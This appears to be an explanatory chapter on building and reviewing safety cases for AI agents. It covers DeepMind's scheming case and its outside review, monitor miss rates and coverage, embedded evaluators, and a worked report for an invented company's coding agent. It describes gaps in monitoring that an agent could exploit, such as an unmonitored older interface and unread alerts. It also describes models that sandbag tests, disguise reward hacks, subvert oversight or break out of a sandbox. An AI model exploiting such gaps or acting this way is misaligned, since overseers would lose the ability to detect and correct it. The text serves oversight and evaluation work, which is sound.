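*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

The company's main claim might be that, for the next three months, the risk of lasting damage from the coding agent is low enough to let it work on server settings. The company would argue that its permission rules block every action whose damage it couldn't undo, and that it notices most other harmful sessions within a day, while it can still repair the damage. A test in which an agent tries every forbidden action provides evidence about the rules. For the monitoring, the company needs to know the miss rate, the coverage and how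 long reviewers take.

Safety engineers use "defeater" for a doubt that would invalidate the argument if it proved justified. For example, the red-team model may have held back, in which case the miss rate is wrong. Or the list of forbidden actions may omit one that the company can't undo. In that case, every test result could be correct and the main claim still false, because the fault is in the argument. The company can answer a defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim so that the doubt no longer applies. It can also accept the remaining risk, but then it should estimate that risk and record who accepted it.

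Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, where a certified design stays the same until somebody decides to change it. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system often depends on a model that another company can update without notice. The invented company's case must therefore list the versions it covers, and it lapses when one of them changes.

### An outside review of DeepMind's case

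Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The case does not depend on a monitor, but it relies on test results much as a monitor-based case does. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, so a model lacking either could not cause such harm. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

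*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) describes a review by six people who each worked on it about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns, so that group discussion wouldn't narrow what they noticed. They then worked out how the model might cause harm, checked each step of the argument for defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and judged how well the evidence supported each claim. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the confirmation bias of the people who had written the case.

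Many of the reviewers' findings concerned the claim itself. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it only as research.

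They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved concealment. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold, but the CrowdStrike crash alone is a serious problem for the premise. If a single bad change can do that much damage, developers can't conclude that a model is harmless just because tests show it isn't stealthy.

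The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In the one on the use of evaluations, they argued that DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests. They also argued that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and that a deployed model might have tools or accumulated context that the tested one lacked. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness.

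All of these objections could apply to a control evaluation, with the red-team model in place of Gemini. Barrett and colleagues go further and argue, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that tests of a black-box model's behaviour alone can never be enough for a decision with such high stakes. In their other counter-cases, they ask for evidence about how the developer builds and runs its systems, and question whether human reviewers can keep up with the speed and volume of an AI's work.

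The review also has limits. The reviewers judged a document that may have been a research exercise by the standard for a deployment decision, and they say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a failing specific to DeepMind. They weighed the evidence by the logic of the likelihood-ratio calculation, but reported the results in words because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. The invented company should be similarly cautious about its own calculated chance of a serious gap.

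Most of their recommendations take little effort to follow. A developer should state which decision the case supports, define the property it claims, and describe the system and the setting in which people will use it. It should justify how long the case stays valid and identify its weakest parts. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the case, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. Reviewers should form their own view of the main risks before reading the developer's.

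### Matching the claim to the test

In DeepMind's case, the evidence supported a narrower claim than the one at the top. A developer that tests control measures can make the same mistake, so it helps to write down the possible claims and what each one requires:

| Claim | Test that supports it | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|
| The machinery works | A scripted test that follows marked cases from the session log to the reviewer's decision | The share of agent activity that enters the machinery, and a repeat after every change |
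| Known cases are caught | A scripted test on labelled harmful and harmless cases | The origin of the cases, how closely they resemble one another, the false alarm rate, and proof that nobody set the threshold on the same cases |
| A stated red team with a stated budget found no failure | An adaptive test of the whole system | The red team's access, effort and find rate, and a definition of failure fixed in advance |
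| The measure will hold in deployment | No test alone; adaptive tests, replays of real incidents and continued random checks each help | A legitimacy argument, reasons to think the red team is as capable as the agent, and conditions that end the approval |

The claims get stronger down the table, but passing the test for a stronger claim doesn't remove the need to test the weaker ones. For example, a red team might find no way past the monitor in a copy of the system, while the live system sends its alerts to an inbox that nobody reads.

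Some published results already separate claims about known cases from claims about adaptive attempts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a monitor for reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score highly in training without doing the task properly. The monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of known hacks. When a model could revise the detected hacks over several rounds with feedback, around 40% of those tested fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic concluded that the monitor was robust to single attempts at disguise but not to repeated revision. It considered the repeated-revision test unrealistically hard, but readers who disagree can still see what it measured.

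### What developers publish now

Anthropic and OpenAI use artificial attacks to test their offline monitoring, which reviews sessions after they finish. At the time of its study, GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about its offline monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80%. A figure like that belongs in the second or third row of the table, depending on who made the attacks and whether they could revise them.

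GovAI concluded from the two companies' publications that outsiders can't assess how well the companies' monitoring works as a whole. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts reached a person. Later filters can discard some of them. If these filters discarded a quarter of the correct flags, a catch rate of 80% would fall to 60% before human review. Charnock and colleagues add that Anthropic has acknowledged it hasn't extensively tested the later stages, including human review.

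GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of artificial attacks that reach human review, and the share of those that reviewers escalate. It also recommends that companies report how long detection takes and make their artificial attacks resemble real ones. Making the attacks realistic is by far the hardest of these, but a company could publish the figures from records it probably keeps already.

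GovAI asks for a breakdown by type of deployment because a high overall share of monitored traffic can hide an important gap. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored. But in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of a sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on the cybersecurity evaluations involved. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to such tests.

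### Evaluators inside the developer

Outsiders can't check most of these figures from a published model, because a miss rate depends on the monitor, filters and reviewers around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model shortly before release is not enough, because some of the most serious risks may arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally.

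In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues date the first one to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that a remote tester would have struggled to find it. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers with deep access to OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had found gaps there too.

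These exercises produced lists of weaknesses. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, wants evaluators to start from a developer's claims and try to verify or refute them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align or control it or its successors:

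1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about it.

The word "never" in the third claim is hard to justify with monitoring results. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of attempts, independently of one another, and has flagged none in three months. The chance that it missed every attempt would be one in five if the agent had made one attempt, and 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000, if the agent had made five. The clean record is therefore strong evidence against frequent attempts but weak evidence against a single one, and it gives no information about activity the monitor didn't read. A developer could more safely claim that it had detected no attempts, and publish the monitor's miss rate and coverage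 alongside that claim.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the approach to monitors, with six claims for evaluators to check. The first is that monitors cover every internal deployment, which evaluators can test by sending marked sessions through each route. Another is that the monitors would detect agents operating inside the company outside its control. That needs an adaptive test as well as a legitimacy argument. They also want evidence that the monitors themselves can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own internal models. A low miss rate can't provide this, because a monitor could catch every test attack and still cooperate with a real one.

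In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one result, a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI and look for subversion in training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four assessors and calls the assessors credible partners, but argues that the access falls short of the original pledge. The phrase "scoped rules of access" in Apollo's announcement fits that reading.

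### Access and publication against security and cost

Developers reasonably worry that evaluators on site may overhear or see things unrelated to the assessment, and that what they learn about a developer's methods could be valuable to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-owned laptops, a separate work area, activity logs, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a rival. They also argue that working on site can be safer than testing remotely, which often means sending model credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weak. This seems right for tests that need deep access, but there is little reason to bring evaluators on site for a test that needs only the ordinary interface of a released model.

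Publication raises a different problem, because an agent might read the report. If the invented company published the transcripts its monitor had missed, a future agent could learn from them, and the company would have to replace those cases in its stored set. Publishing that the monitor missed 8% of attempts reveals much less, since the figure doesn't identify which attempts it missed. The company can therefore publish the rates, the test design, and the red team's access and budget, and show the transcripts only to trusted reviewers.

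Redaction rules still have to stop the company from withholding results as secret just because they are embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the developer request redactions only on narrow grounds agreed in advance, while the evaluator keeps editorial control and says whether a redaction affects the conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, also calls for editorial control. Under its conditions, AI companies may not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings.

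Charnock and colleagues mention a clause that lets the developer withdraw before the findings appear, as one way to make developers more willing to take part. Such a clause would let developers hide bad results. If ten developers commissioned assessments and the three with bad results withdrew, the public would see only seven good reports. A developer that insists on the clause should at least announce the assessment before it starts, so that people notice if no report follows.

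These checks can take a lot of time and money. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days on site investigating how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident, but needed six. They went through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI models that helped them used roughly $400,000 of computing credit. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on a single round of comments on DeepMind's case. Few organisations can do such work, and evaluators who move into one developer's office have less time for everyone else.

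Results also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models, monitors and permissions. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence of inspectors, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Because inspectors who stay for years may grow too close to the people they inspect, Charnock and colleagues also suggest that coworkers based elsewhere review the findings from time to time.

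The case for continuous access is strong for the largest developers. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and even a $400,000 investigation looks cheap by comparison. A smaller company that runs somebody else's model on its own servers has less to lose and fewer secrets to protect. It could hire an outside tester before it first approves the agent and after major changes. In between, employees from outside the monitoring team could repeat the scripted tests.

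### A report for the invented company

The invented company does this, and then publishes the following report on its coding agent. The intervals are at the 95% level.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Agent, monitor and permission rules in the versions of 1 December 2026, with the alert threshold at 5 |
| Tester | An outside security firm on a fixed fee, using red-team models from two developers |
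| Access | The monitor's instructions, the threshold and the permission rules, but no passwords; feedback from substitute monitors only |
| Effort | £50,000, including failed runs; the held-out monitor's miss rate was 4% at £100, 6% at £1,000, 7% at £10,000 and 8% at £50,000 |
| Find rate | 14 of 20 planted flaws, or 70% (46% to 88%): all 10 broken connections, but only 4 of 10 faults in the monitor's instructions |
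| Miss rate | 24 of 300 harmful attempts, or 8% (4% to 15%) |
| False alarm rate | 100 of about 10,000 ordinary sessions, or 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| Coverage | The monitor reads 80% of sessions, and none of those that start through an older interface |
| Human review | Reviewers acted correctly on 90% of flagged attacks, usually within six hours; the longest delay was three days |
| Not tested | Attacks spread over several sessions |
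| Expiry date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the agent, the monitor or the rules change, or if reviewers confirm a serious violation |

The 300 attempts consist of ten on each of 30 tasks that the red team had not used in development. The company estimated the correlation between attempts on the same task at 0.2, so the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. Without this correction, the interval for the miss rate would have been 5% to 12%.

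The estimated miss rate of 8% is below the company's 10% threshold for a serious gap, but the top of the interval is well above it, so the company can't claim that its monitor has no such gap. If the miss rate stayed at 8%, the company would need the equivalent of nearly 900 independent attempts to bring the top of the interval below 10%. The true miss rate could also be higher than the test suggests, because the red team found fewer than half of the faults planted in the monitor's instructions and was still making slow progress when the money ran out.

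For attacks like the red team's, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor reads and flags and the reviewers handle correctly is about

0.80 × 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.66, or 66%,

if attacks are as common in the unread sessions as in the others. An agent that knew about the older interface could make sure that they weren't, so the company should close that interface or monitor it before it spends more on improving the monitor.

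The managers can publish the measured rates and say what the red team did and did not find, but the main claim needs more work. The argument for it depended on the company noticing most harmful sessions within a day, and the three-day delay happened because nobody read alerts over a long weekend. Until the company has reviewers on duty every day, it should keep the agent off the live servers whenever no reviewer is working.
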